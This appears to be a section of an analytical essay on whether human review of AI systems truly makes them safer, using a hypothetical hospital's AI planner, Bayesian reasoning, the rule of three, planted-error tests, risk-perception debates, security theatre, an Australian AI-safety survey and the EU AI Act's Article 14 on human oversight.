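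Trust is hard to measure because the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict, with advice from a simulated AI system, whether university students would graduate or drop out. The trust people reported correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with the advice, so differences in one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the system just as much. A survey could therefore record a fall in trust while patients went on accepting every plan.

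### How much a label reveals

People can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a sign of control should change their minds. Suppose that 100 of 200 supervised AI systems are supervised effectively, and that the organisations running 95 of those and 90 of the others can truthfully say "a human reviews this". Of the 185 systems this is true of, 95 are effectively supervised, so the statement should raise someone's confidence that a system's supervision is effective from 50% to about 51%. If 80 of the effectively supervised systems and 10 of the others would pass a certain test, then 80 of the 90 that pass are effectively supervised, and a pass should raise that confidence from 50% to about 89%.

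The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (share of effective arrangements with the sign ÷ share of ineffective arrangements with the sign)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. All shares in this table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Effective arrangements | Ineffective arrangements | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
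| "A human reviews this" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| No such statement | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Test passed | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Test failed | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

A missing statement is more informative here than a statement, but few people will ever find one missing. Combining weak signs doesn't help much either. If a signature, an override button and a named supervisor each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and were independent, together they would raise the belief from 50% to only 54%. They probably aren't independent, since a hospital that wants to look careful can provide all three. Even a good test can't settle the matter for someone with strong reasons for doubt, because a person who began at 10% would reach only 47% after a pass.

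A law that requires every system to have a reviewer makes a reviewer's presence less informative about safety, because organisations with poor supervision must now have one too. Suppose that before the law 100 of 200 systems were safe, and that 80 of the safe systems and 40 of the unsafe ones had a reviewer. The other 20 safe systems relied on something else, such as automatic braking. Someone who learned that a system had a reviewer could then be 67% confident that it was safe. After the law, all 200 have a reviewer. Even if the new reviewers made 20 of the unsafe systems safe, that figure would fall to 60%, because 120 of the 200 systems with reviewers would be safe.

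By Bayes' rule, a polished interface is some evidence of a good model if the two tend to go together across developers, though Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter standard. This evidence helps people choose between products, but it doesn't help them notice that a product they already use has got worse.

### From signs to judgments

Few patients will do this arithmetic. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes what people do instead. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model borrows from psychologists' work on how people judge each other's personalities. People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. The inference is accurate only if relevant cues exist and are available, and if the person notices them and gives them the right weight.

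At BetterTogether, the doctor's signature is easy to notice but barely relevant. The doctors' catch rate is highly relevant, but it isn't available because the hospital has never measured it. If the hospital published it deep in an annual report, most patients would miss it. A patient who found it might misread it, since a catch rate of 50% sounds alarming, but doctors with that rate can still be useful if they rarely spoil good plans.

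Some cues are persuasive but irrelevant. Schlicker and colleagues mention human-like design, which can increase trust even though developers can add it to any system, good or bad. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that companies may deliberately manipulate such cues, and that well-meaning designers may mislead users by paying too little attention to how people judge trustworthiness.

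People also rely on secondary cues, such as certificates and colleagues' recommendations, which come from someone else's assessment. These save a lot of effort, and most patients couldn't evaluate DocBot themselves. But whoever supplies the cue may lie, as Volkswagen did with its emissions data, make a mistake, or leave out whatever looks bad. Even honest, competent advice can mislead someone with different needs. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies skin cancers with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A light-skinned patient who wants 90% accuracy could truthfully recommend it to a dark-skinned patient with the same standard, who would be wrong to follow the recommendation.

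Secondary cues can also make one piece of evidence look like several. A patient may hear that the doctor, the hospital's board and the health ministry all approve of DocBot. If the board counted signatures and the ministry read the board's report, the patient has heard about the same signatures three times.

The model is conceptual and doesn't predict how large any of these errors will be. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used it to study how people judge medical agents based on language models. They found that third-party involvement in developing and testing the systems strongly influenced these judgments. It makes sense for patients to look for outside testing, provided the testers would have reported a bad result.

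### When experience corrects trust

People don't need certificates to judge a system whose failures are frequent, quick, visible and easy to attribute. If a navigation app picks a bad route on one trip in ten, someone who makes 20 trips has an 88% chance of getting at least one bad route. They find out the same day and know what to blame, so their trust will soon reflect how good the app is.

Doctors may never see DocBot's worst errors. If one plan in 10,000 contains a lethal mistake, a doctor who reviews 1,000 plans has about a 10% chance of encountering one. The harm may appear months later in another department, where it looks like the illness getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people gave a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests. This habit does little damage with navigation apps, but when harms are rare, it makes people confident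 without good reason. Errors at the start of someone's experience with a system also lower trust more than later ones.

Experience can even move trust in the wrong direction. A patient who sees a doctor correct one of DocBot's plans learns that DocBot makes mistakes and that the doctor catches some of them. That patient may feel less safe than one whose doctor missed the same mistake.

The rule of three puts a limit on what a clean record can show. If there have been no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

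(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the approximation for n above 30 and credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons at the time were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Eypasch calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another, though the real rates may have been much lower.

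If BetterTogether treats 3,000 patients without a lethal error, its rate of lethal errors could still be as high as one in 1,000. That assumes the hospital would have noticed every lethal error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the hospital discovers only a share d of its lethal errors, the limit for n patients becomes 3/(n × d). If it discovers a fifth of them, the limit rises to one in 200.

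The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. Results from three thousand similar patients are weak evidence about an unusual one, and a major software update may make those results irrelevant.

### Planting errors

An organisation that can't wait for rare failures can slip outputs it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's normal work. It counts how many the reviewer catches and intercepts the rest before they do harm. If it also mixes in outputs it knows to be right, it can measure the reviewer's false override rate.

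The experiment by Spillner and colleagues worked much like this. They made four of the system's 15 predictions wrong. Participants agreed with about 73% of the predictions and were right 73% of the time, no better than the system alone. Each question had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction always produced the right one. The figures therefore imply that an average participant corrected two of the four errors and spoiled two of the 11 correct predictions. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that people had made no difference. The participants were members of the public and the stakes were imagined, so the numbers don't carry over to doctors.

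Planted errors can be a very informative test of whether a reviewer is effective. Suppose an effective reviewer catches each error 80% of the time and an ineffective reviewer 10% of the time. If a reviewer catches two in a row, the probability that they are effective rises from 50% to 98%, as long as the two catches are independent. But two wrong doses of the same drug are hardly independent tests, because a reviewer who knows that drug will catch both.

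More basically, the tester can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. Real errors may be subtler, like the silent defects that most programmers missed. Reviewers may also concentrate harder than usual because they expect a test, and frequent planted errors may themselves keep reviewers alert. A small test also can't show that a reviewer is excellent. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors might still miss 10% of such errors in the long run.

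### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

Planted errors measure what a reviewer notices, but not whether review helps patients. A hospital could test that by randomly assigning plans to review or no review and comparing the harm in each group, counting severe harms more heavily. The result would include the effects of false overrides, delays and anything else that review changes.

The rarer the harm, the more patients a hospital needs to test whether review prevents it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in serious harm from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups, one with review and one without. To detect a drop from 0.02% to 0.01%, it would need about 235,000 in each. The test also raises an ethical problem, because one group goes without a safeguard that may work.

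A cheaper design has doctors review every patient's plan, so no patient loses that protection. The hospital stores DocBot's original plan alongside the doctor's final version, and independent experts judge both without knowing which is which. The result is only as good as the experts' judgment, and it can't show whether having to review plans makes doctors less careful elsewhere.

### Auditing approvals and overrides

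Override audits use decisions that reviewers have already made. The number of overrides shows little by itself, since good and bad reviewers can change the same share of plans. Auditors need to determine which overrides were right and also examine a sample of approvals, since that is where missed errors are.

High agreement is equally hard to interpret because, as Spillner and colleagues point out, people may agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer themselves. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the size of the AI's effect on decision quality varied considerably between studies.

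Auditors could learn more if reviewers recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's. But this changes the process the audit is meant to measure. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first accepted wrong predictions more often than people who saw the prediction straight away. Auditors also need to know the right answer so they can compare judgments against it. In medicine the right answer may never become clear, and an auditor who knows what happened to the patient may judge the doctor too harshly.

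### Incident records and outside reviewers

Incident data come from real use, so they can expose failures that no tester imagined. They are much worse at showing how often failures happen. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where surveyed residents reported no burglaries. If 99% of residents responded in one city and 10% in the other, only the first result is good evidence that burglary is rare. Voluntary reports of drug side effects from doctors and patients have the same problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using them to estimate how common a side effect is. A hospital's incident count may double because the hospital has become more dangerous or because its staff have become more willing to admit mistakes.

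Outside reviewers have less reason to overlook bad news, though that depends on who chooses and pays them. O'Neill argues that audits deserve to be linked with trust only if they can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues note that experts who vouch for a system may not bear its risks. Reviews also depend on what information reviewers can access. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, relied on material that Anthropic supplied.

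The findings must also reach the people who need them in a form they can use. O'Neill observes that polls showed trust falling over decades of increasing scrutiny of institutions. She acknowledges that some of the distrust may have been deserved, but she also blames reports that ordinary people can't interpret. Simplifying the reports can remove information people need. A school league table that counts exam passes is easy to read, but it relies on a good mark meaning the same in every subject. A single safety score for BetterTogether would similarly hide whether its doctors catch the lethal errors or only the minor ones.

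## Whether policy should follow perceived or measured risk

A government may have good evidence that a technology is safe while the public fears it, or that a safeguard is useless while the public finds it comforting. It then has to decide whether to base policy on the harm it expects or on the danger people perceive.

### Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural contaminant, and every resident thinks it may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents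 distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

Portney then asks how large the annual benefits of removing the contaminant would be. Economists usually measure benefits by what people would pay, which gives $1 million. Counting only the cancers prevented gives zero.

In a second version of the question, the contaminant comes from a factory and the polluter is being sued. Would someone who answered "$1 million" also make the polluter pay $1 million a year in damages, on the same evidence? A person can consistently count the fear as a real harm to the residents and still think it unfair to charge a company for a danger that doesn't exist.

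Whately, Massachusetts, faced a milder version of this choice when agricultural pesticides got into its groundwater. A new water supply for 200 households cost $4 million, or $20,000 each. Economists at the University of Massachusetts had valued the health risk from the old supply at less than $50,000 in total. But that risk was not zero, and people who remembered asbestos and atomic testing had some reason to doubt official reassurance.

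### A town with a useless filter

Now suppose that a neighbouring town's water contains something that kills one of its 1,000 residents each year. The director installs a filter that doesn't remove it. The residents see the filter, conclude that the water is safe and stop worrying.

Residents misjudge the risk in both towns, but the consequences of leaving them mistaken differ. If Happyville's director does nothing, the water makes nobody ill, and the residents keep demanding action. In the second town, someone dies every year, but residents who trust the filter see no reason to ask for a better one, and politicians have little to gain from raising the subject. Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel (1984) note in *Public protection against misperceived risks* that people may underestimate dangers such as floods, and that politicians often ignore advice to make protection compulsory or prefer to compensate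 victims directly. Compensation can pay for flood repairs, but it can't undo the deaths in the second town.

The contrast has limits, because unwarranted fear can also sustain itself and cause deaths. People who are afraid to drink the tap water never find out that it is harmless, and some Americans probably died because they drove instead of flying in 2001. Still, frightened people push for change, which falsely reassured people have no reason to do.

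### The argument for expected harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants regulation to follow expected harm in both towns. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, uses the title's word for both errors, fear without much danger and neglect of serious danger. He attributes them to bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited time and mental capacity and so rely on shortcuts that sometimes mislead them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

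1. Safety rules exist to protect people's lives and welfare.
2. A rule can only protect people from harms that would otherwise happen.
3. People's fears often differ from expected harm because of predictable errors. For example, Sunstein argues that strong emotion can make people ignore how unlikely a danger is.
4. Rules should therefore follow expected harm, weighed against the cost of reducing it, even when the public fears something else.

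On this view, Happyville's director should refuse the treatment plant and the neighbouring town's director should replace the filter. Officials still have to respect what people value. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* quotes Sunstein that it would be undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

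The second step needs care, because a rule that prevents no cancer might still prevent some harm by reducing fear, which is unpleasant in itself and changes what people do. But Sunstein's best-known critics object mainly to the third step.

### Mistakes or values?

Cultural cognition is the tendency to adopt beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should work. Someone who distrusts big business, for instance, may be quicker to believe that a factory's emissions are dangerous. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, build their reply to Sunstein on this idea:

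1. People's beliefs about a risk partly express what they think of the activity that causes it.
2. In a democracy, the law should respond to citizens' values.
3. Officials therefore can't dismiss a belief about risk as a simple mistake whenever experts disagree with it.

An experiment published by Kahan and colleagues in 2017 supports the first premise. They showed people a table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited a person's politics. So careful thought may not bring the public round to the experts' view.

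But this doesn't make the resulting beliefs worth following. A liberal and a conservative who read the same table in opposite ways can't both be right about crime, and presumably both want less of it, so a law based on the wrong reading would fail them both. Sunstein similarly replies that cultural cognition is largely a product of bounded rationality, and the Cultural Cognition Project acknowledges that most decision scientists now agree.

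*Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's work by Braman, Kahan, Slovic and John Gastil, suggests a different defence of expert cost-benefit analysis. By leaving cultural conflict out of the calculation, such analysis may keep the law from becoming a contest over whose way of life the state endorses. That would be a reason to use it even if the experts' calculations were not neutral.

Slovic also has a stronger argument, which holds even if the public is wrong about the facts. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, list nine ways to express the deaths that a chemical plant causes, including deaths per million people, deaths per ton produced and loss of life expectancy. Choosing between them requires a value judgment. Suppose errors at one hospital kill two 20-year-olds who would have lived another 60 years, and errors at another kill five 80-year-olds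 who would have lived another eight. More people die at the second hospital, but 120 years of life are lost at the first and 40 at the second. Statistical expertise can't settle which is worse, or whether a death from a risk someone chose should count the same as a death from a risk that others imposed.

Slovic and Weber go further and claim that there is no "objective risk", since every estimate depends on assumptions and judgment. That is too strong, because whether Happyville's contaminant causes cancer doesn't depend on anyone's values, even if the toxicologists' estimate depends partly on their judgment. Policymakers should use evidence to estimate how many people a system is likely to harm and how badly, and give the public a say in how much each harm matters. Sunstein's own distinction between values and errors of fact allows for this.

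### When fear itself counts

The economist Robert Pollak put the phrase "imagined risks" in the title of a 1998 paper on cost-benefit analysis. Economists who study such risks ask whether an unfounded fear can justify spending money. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling them. But perceived risk still matters, because fear is a form of suffering and because people act on what they believe. A simple way to keep these effects apart is to add up four costs:

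total cost = physical harm + fear + avoidance + cost of the safeguard

Avoidance covers whatever people spend, give up or suffer to escape a danger they perceive. If avoiding the danger injures them, as driving instead of flying may, those injuries should be counted under either avoidance or physical harm, but not both.

Suppose each of Happyville's residents spends $300 a year on bottled water and would pay another $200 to be rid of the worry. The water does no physical harm, so these are the only costs of doing nothing, and they total $500,000 a year. A treatment plant that ended both the worry and the bottled water would be worth building if it cost less than that, although it would prevent no cancer. The residents' willingness to pay would justify a plant costing up to $1 million, but half of that would buy protection from a cancer that the water doesn't cause. The $300 figure is invented,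 but Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) found in a large national survey that people with direct experience of the risk from tap water were more likely to drink bottled water.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, turned Portney's story into a formal model. A benevolent director decides whether to invest in cleaning the water, and the citizens, who wrongly believe that it is contaminated, respond to the decision. Let x be the investment, a(x) the citizens' response and W social welfare. The model compares two directors:

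populist: choose x to maximise W(x, a(x)), calculated with the citizens' beliefs

paternalistic: choose x to maximise W(x, a(x)), calculated with the director's own beliefs

The populist director invests. More surprisingly, the paternalistic director may also invest, despite believing that the water is clean. Either director has to allow for how citizens act on their own beliefs. With the figures above, a director who gave no weight to fear would still pay up to $300,000 a year to stop people buying bottled water they don't need.

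The plant would achieve this only if people trust it. Residents who don't believe officials about the contaminant may not believe them about the plant either. Information may also be cheaper. If a $50,000 campaign persuaded half the residents, the total cost would fall to $300,000, less than the $400,000 cost of a plant. Portney rules this out by assuming that the residents can't be convinced, but a real government should try to persuade them first. Johansson-Stenman works out rules for when such information is worth its cost.

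The same reasoning covers people who are too calm. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) includes taxes on unhealthy food among the policies that can correct for mistaken beliefs. According to *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, how much a regulator should change a policy depends, in many situations, on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's own, not on whether people are too frightened or too confident. For example, a public beach is worth less if frightened people stay away or if overconfident people swim in dangerous currents, so either error could lead a council to spend less on it.

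### The cost of a useless signature

The same four costs can be worked out for BetterTogether. Suppose it treats 10,000 patients a year and DocBot makes a lethal error in one in 1,000 plans. If nobody reviews the plans, 2,000 worried patients pay $300 each for a second opinion, which catches half of the lethal errors in their plans. Each patient would also pay $100 to be free of worry. The hospital could instead have doctors sign the plans without reading them, or do a proper review that catches half of the lethal errors. Either would reassure patients completely. Each death counts as a $10 million cost, close to the figures American regulators use.

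| | No review | Signature only | Proper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Physical harm | $90 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Fear | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance (second opinions) | $0.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| Total | $91.6 million | $100.5 million | $53 million |

The signature saves $1.1 million in fear and second opinions, net of its own cost, but one more patient dies because nobody seeks a second opinion. The larger loss is that the hospital never introduces a proper review, which worried patients might have demanded. Five more patients die for each year that the signature delays that review.

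Removing the signature would make patients feel less safe but leave them better off. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) argue in *Beneficial safety decreases* that when people misjudge risk and so take more of it than they intend, a regulator can sometimes improve welfare by making their surroundings "less safe" in common perception. The signature is an easy case because removing it takes away no real protection.

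The ranking of the first two columns depends on what the second opinions catch. If they caught nothing, ten patients would die with or without the signature, but the signature's net benefit would be $1.1 million higher than that of no review, so reassurance can be worth paying for even when it doesn't change the danger.

### Feeling secure and being secure

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He distinguishes the feeling of security from the reality, which depends on how likely an attack is and how well the defences work. He usually criticises security theatre, but his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* defended some of it.

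Schneier's main example was the electronic bracelets that some hospitals put on newborns to prevent kidnapping. Strangers abducted about one American baby in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent little harm. But they were cheap, and they comforted parents whose fear of abduction far exceeded the risk. Schneier took a similar view of the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies adopted after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982. A poisoner with a syringe could still get past it, but it helped reduce an exaggerated fear to match the actual danger. That fear was expensive; Slovic and Weber report that the seven deaths led to more than 125,000 stories in print and cost the manufacturer over $1 billion.

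This defence works only if the danger is small, people fear it more than they should, and the reassurance takes little to provide. BetterTogether's signature takes little to provide, but ten deaths a year is not a small danger.

One objection is that such reassurance is dishonest, and how serious this is depends on what people are told. A bracelet that sets off an alarm offers a little protection, and a hospital can describe it truthfully. A doctor who signs to certify a review without having read the plan is lying, and takes away the patient's chance to go elsewhere. The useless dial relieved real suffering in patients with panic disorder, but only because the researchers told them it worked.

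People may also find out. Suppose that second opinions catch nothing, so the signature saves $1.1 million a year, but there is a 10% chance each year that a newspaper exposes it. If exposure led patients to refuse good treatment, at a cost of $20 million, the expected loss would be $2 million a year, which is more than the signature saves. Exposed officials would also find it harder to reassure people truthfully, as Happyville's director does.

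The organisation that judges whether people are too afraid often benefits from calming them. Schneier could check the bracelets against two decades of recorded abductions. Many AI systems have no such record, so a company that thinks its customers are too worried may be wrong.

### Control for its own sake

Suppose officials at a welfare office wrongly reject 5% of claims and an algorithm wrongly rejects 2%. The algorithm is better by this measure, but a claimant it wrongly rejects may object that nobody listened, nobody can explain the decision and nobody has the power to reverse it. Lowering the error rate to 1% would halve the number of people with this complaint without resolving it for the rest. The objection assumes that people are entitled to contest what the state decides about them, however rarely it is wrong. Similarly, courts have to give every defendant a hearing even if they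 seldom convict innocent people.

As with the option to take over a driverless car, the test is whether people would still want control if it did nothing to reduce errors. Those who wouldn't are seeking safety, so evidence about catch rates and false override rates should influence them. Others want control for the sake of dignity, accountability or a fair hearing. That preference doesn't rest on a factual error, so even Sunstein's approach gives officials no reason to ignore it. But if human review raised the error rate from the algorithm's 2% to 3%, ten more people in every 1,000 would get a wrong decision, and they might have preferred accuracy.

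In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a hearing that can't change the result. They let some students give their opinion before the experimenter set them a work goal, let others do so only afterwards, and gave the rest no chance to speak. Students thought the procedure was fairest if they had spoken beforehand, but speaking too late still seemed fairer than not speaking. People evidently value being heard, which unfortunately means an organisation can make a process feel fair by holding hearings that change nothing.

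A right of appeal therefore requires actual control over the decision, even when people want that right for reasons other than safety. An agency could check for this control by having independent experts identify claimants who were wrongly rejected, then counting how many of them won their appeals. Polish job seekers whose advisers could seldom use their override had no effective safeguard and only a weak form of appeal.

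People who talk about "human control" don't always make clear what they want. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two new Reddit communities about AI agents. They found that members of r/openclaw, who run agents themselves, were mostly concerned with permissions, limits and ways to undo an agent's actions. Members of r/moltbook, a forum about a social network for AI agents, were more concerned with who is responsible for what an agent posts and whether to treat it as a legitimate participant. The evidence is thin, since it covers 698 threads from about a week and a single analyst assigned the themes. The main statistical model also classified 79% of the r/moltbook discussion as about reliability, which fits the legitimacy interpretation poorly. But the ambiguity matters for polls, because the eight in ten Americans who want the government to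 prioritise human control of AI may not all want the same thing.

### Airline safety as a standard for AI

The public in Happyville is more worried than the experts, but a recent survey found that Australians expect a level of safety that AI is far from meeting, according to expert forecasts. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying carries a risk of death of about one in 30 million per flight and kills about 150 people a year. Noetel estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. Forecasters give a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

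Unlike the aviation figure, which counts actual deaths, the AI figure is a forecast of something that has never happened, so no record can show whether 2% or 12% is closer to the truth. Noetel points out that the forecasters have done well in prediction tournaments, but those results come from questions that have since been resolved.

The ratio also depends on how one converts a chance of catastrophe into deaths. A risk 4,000 times that of aviation would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year. If the 2% forecast is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is about 2.2 million a year, or 14,000 times that of aviation. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of them, the ratio is 1,400. The definition of "catastrophe" alone therefore changes the ratio tenfold, and comparing the risk per flight instead of deaths per year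 would change it again. The general conclusion is more robust than the figure of 4,000, because even the lower ratio would remain above 1 if the forecast were a thousand times too high.

It is less clear what the 94% had in mind. Someone asked about "AI systems" may think of a chatbot or a medical tool rather than the end of civilisation, and respondents give up nothing by demanding airline safety in a survey. Applying the airline standard to individual products could also do harm. A driverless car that halved road deaths would still be far more dangerous per mile than an airliner, so banning it for failing that standard would lead to more deaths. It is better to compare a system with whatever it would replace. Nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust, but their answers don't show whether they would distrust a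 test that detected nothing.

The questions about what people would give up for safety are more useful. Most respondents (80%) would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This preference need not conflict with a policy based on expected harm. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the reduction would save 360 million lives on average. To cancel that out, the delay would have to cause 36 million deaths a year, which is more than half of all the deaths in the world. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the figure drops to 3.6 million a year, and lost medical progress might conceivably cause that many deaths. These calculations all assume the reduction in risk stated in the question, and nobody has shown that a ten-year delay would achieve it.

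## What laws and organisations can do about the gap

If a law requires only a human reviewer, a hospital can comply by having doctors sign treatment plans they haven't read. The European Union's AI Act requires more than that, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet, and courts may struggle to enforce them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

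Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them rejects half of all false matches. If they judge independently, both will accept a quarter of the false matches, but if the second follows the first, both will accept half. The second check also increases the share of true matches rejected, to almost 10% if each person independently rejects 5%. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities where it seems disproportionate, although police have made wrongful arrests after false matches.

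None of this binds anyone yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

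The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets them. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that the delay is not a general pause. The extra time could help human oversight if the remaining standards specify how an organisation must show that its reviewers catch errors.

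### Why over-reliance is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will be easy to enforce, partly because it places the duty on the provider. DocBot's developer can add an on-screen warning, but only the hospital can give tired doctors fewer plans to review. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include dealing with automation bias. Their reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

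Proving a breach is also difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval shows little because careful doctors miss errors too. Demonstrating a bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, which would be expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. Experts could examine what reviewers learned about automation bias and how quickly they made decisions. A doctor who approves 200 plans in ten minutes can't have read them. But a slow approval doesn't prove that the doctor checked well, since most of the programmers who missed silent defects had done some checking.

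Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers a result unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer might reasonably consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on the provider's threshold. A court would therefore struggle to decide whether a reviewer who accepted the list had relied too much on the tool.

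Even successful enforcement might not make people safer. In the European Commission's experiment on discrimination, users of the biased system knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and it still influenced them. Warnings can also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose DocBot is wrong 10% of the time, and a doctor catches 30% of its errors and spoils 2% of its good plans. Review then lowers the error rate to 8.8%. If a warning leads the doctor to catch 40% of the errors but spoil 5% of the good plans, the error rate becomes 10.5%, which is worse than no review.

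Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage this kind of overcorrection, because the law mentions over-reliance but not excessive distrust. The extra mistakes would harm the organisations using the system and the people it is used to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the rules cover other biases and change as evidence accumulates. That would be better than a fixed warning, but it would leave courts to interpret unsettled research.

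A provider can also avoid Article 14 by assessing its own system as not high-risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Reviewers may follow the system anyway, but the article's provision on automation bias would not apply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider that provision before claiming the exemption.

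### Twelve flawed assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. The two about the technology are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. But a system won't refer an emergency it doesn't recognise. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's National Health Service used, sometimes failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks.

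Seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. One is that explanations improve oversight. In an experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations. Another is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes it. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume the process is automated and apply effective oversight to it. This would prevent an organisation from avoiding safeguards by calling its system "decision support".

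The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to reduce harm. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

The EDPS illustrates its list of assumptions mostly with failures, so the list can't show how often each one is wrong. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff had the authority to reject their screening tool's scores and often did, for good reasons. The assumptions are most useful as questions to ask before relying on a reviewer.

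### Proof before use

Green's survey found no policy that requires testing algorithms and their overseers together. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that a government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it before using it for a high-stakes decision. Green calls this institutional oversight because it makes leaders accountable for the choice of tool.

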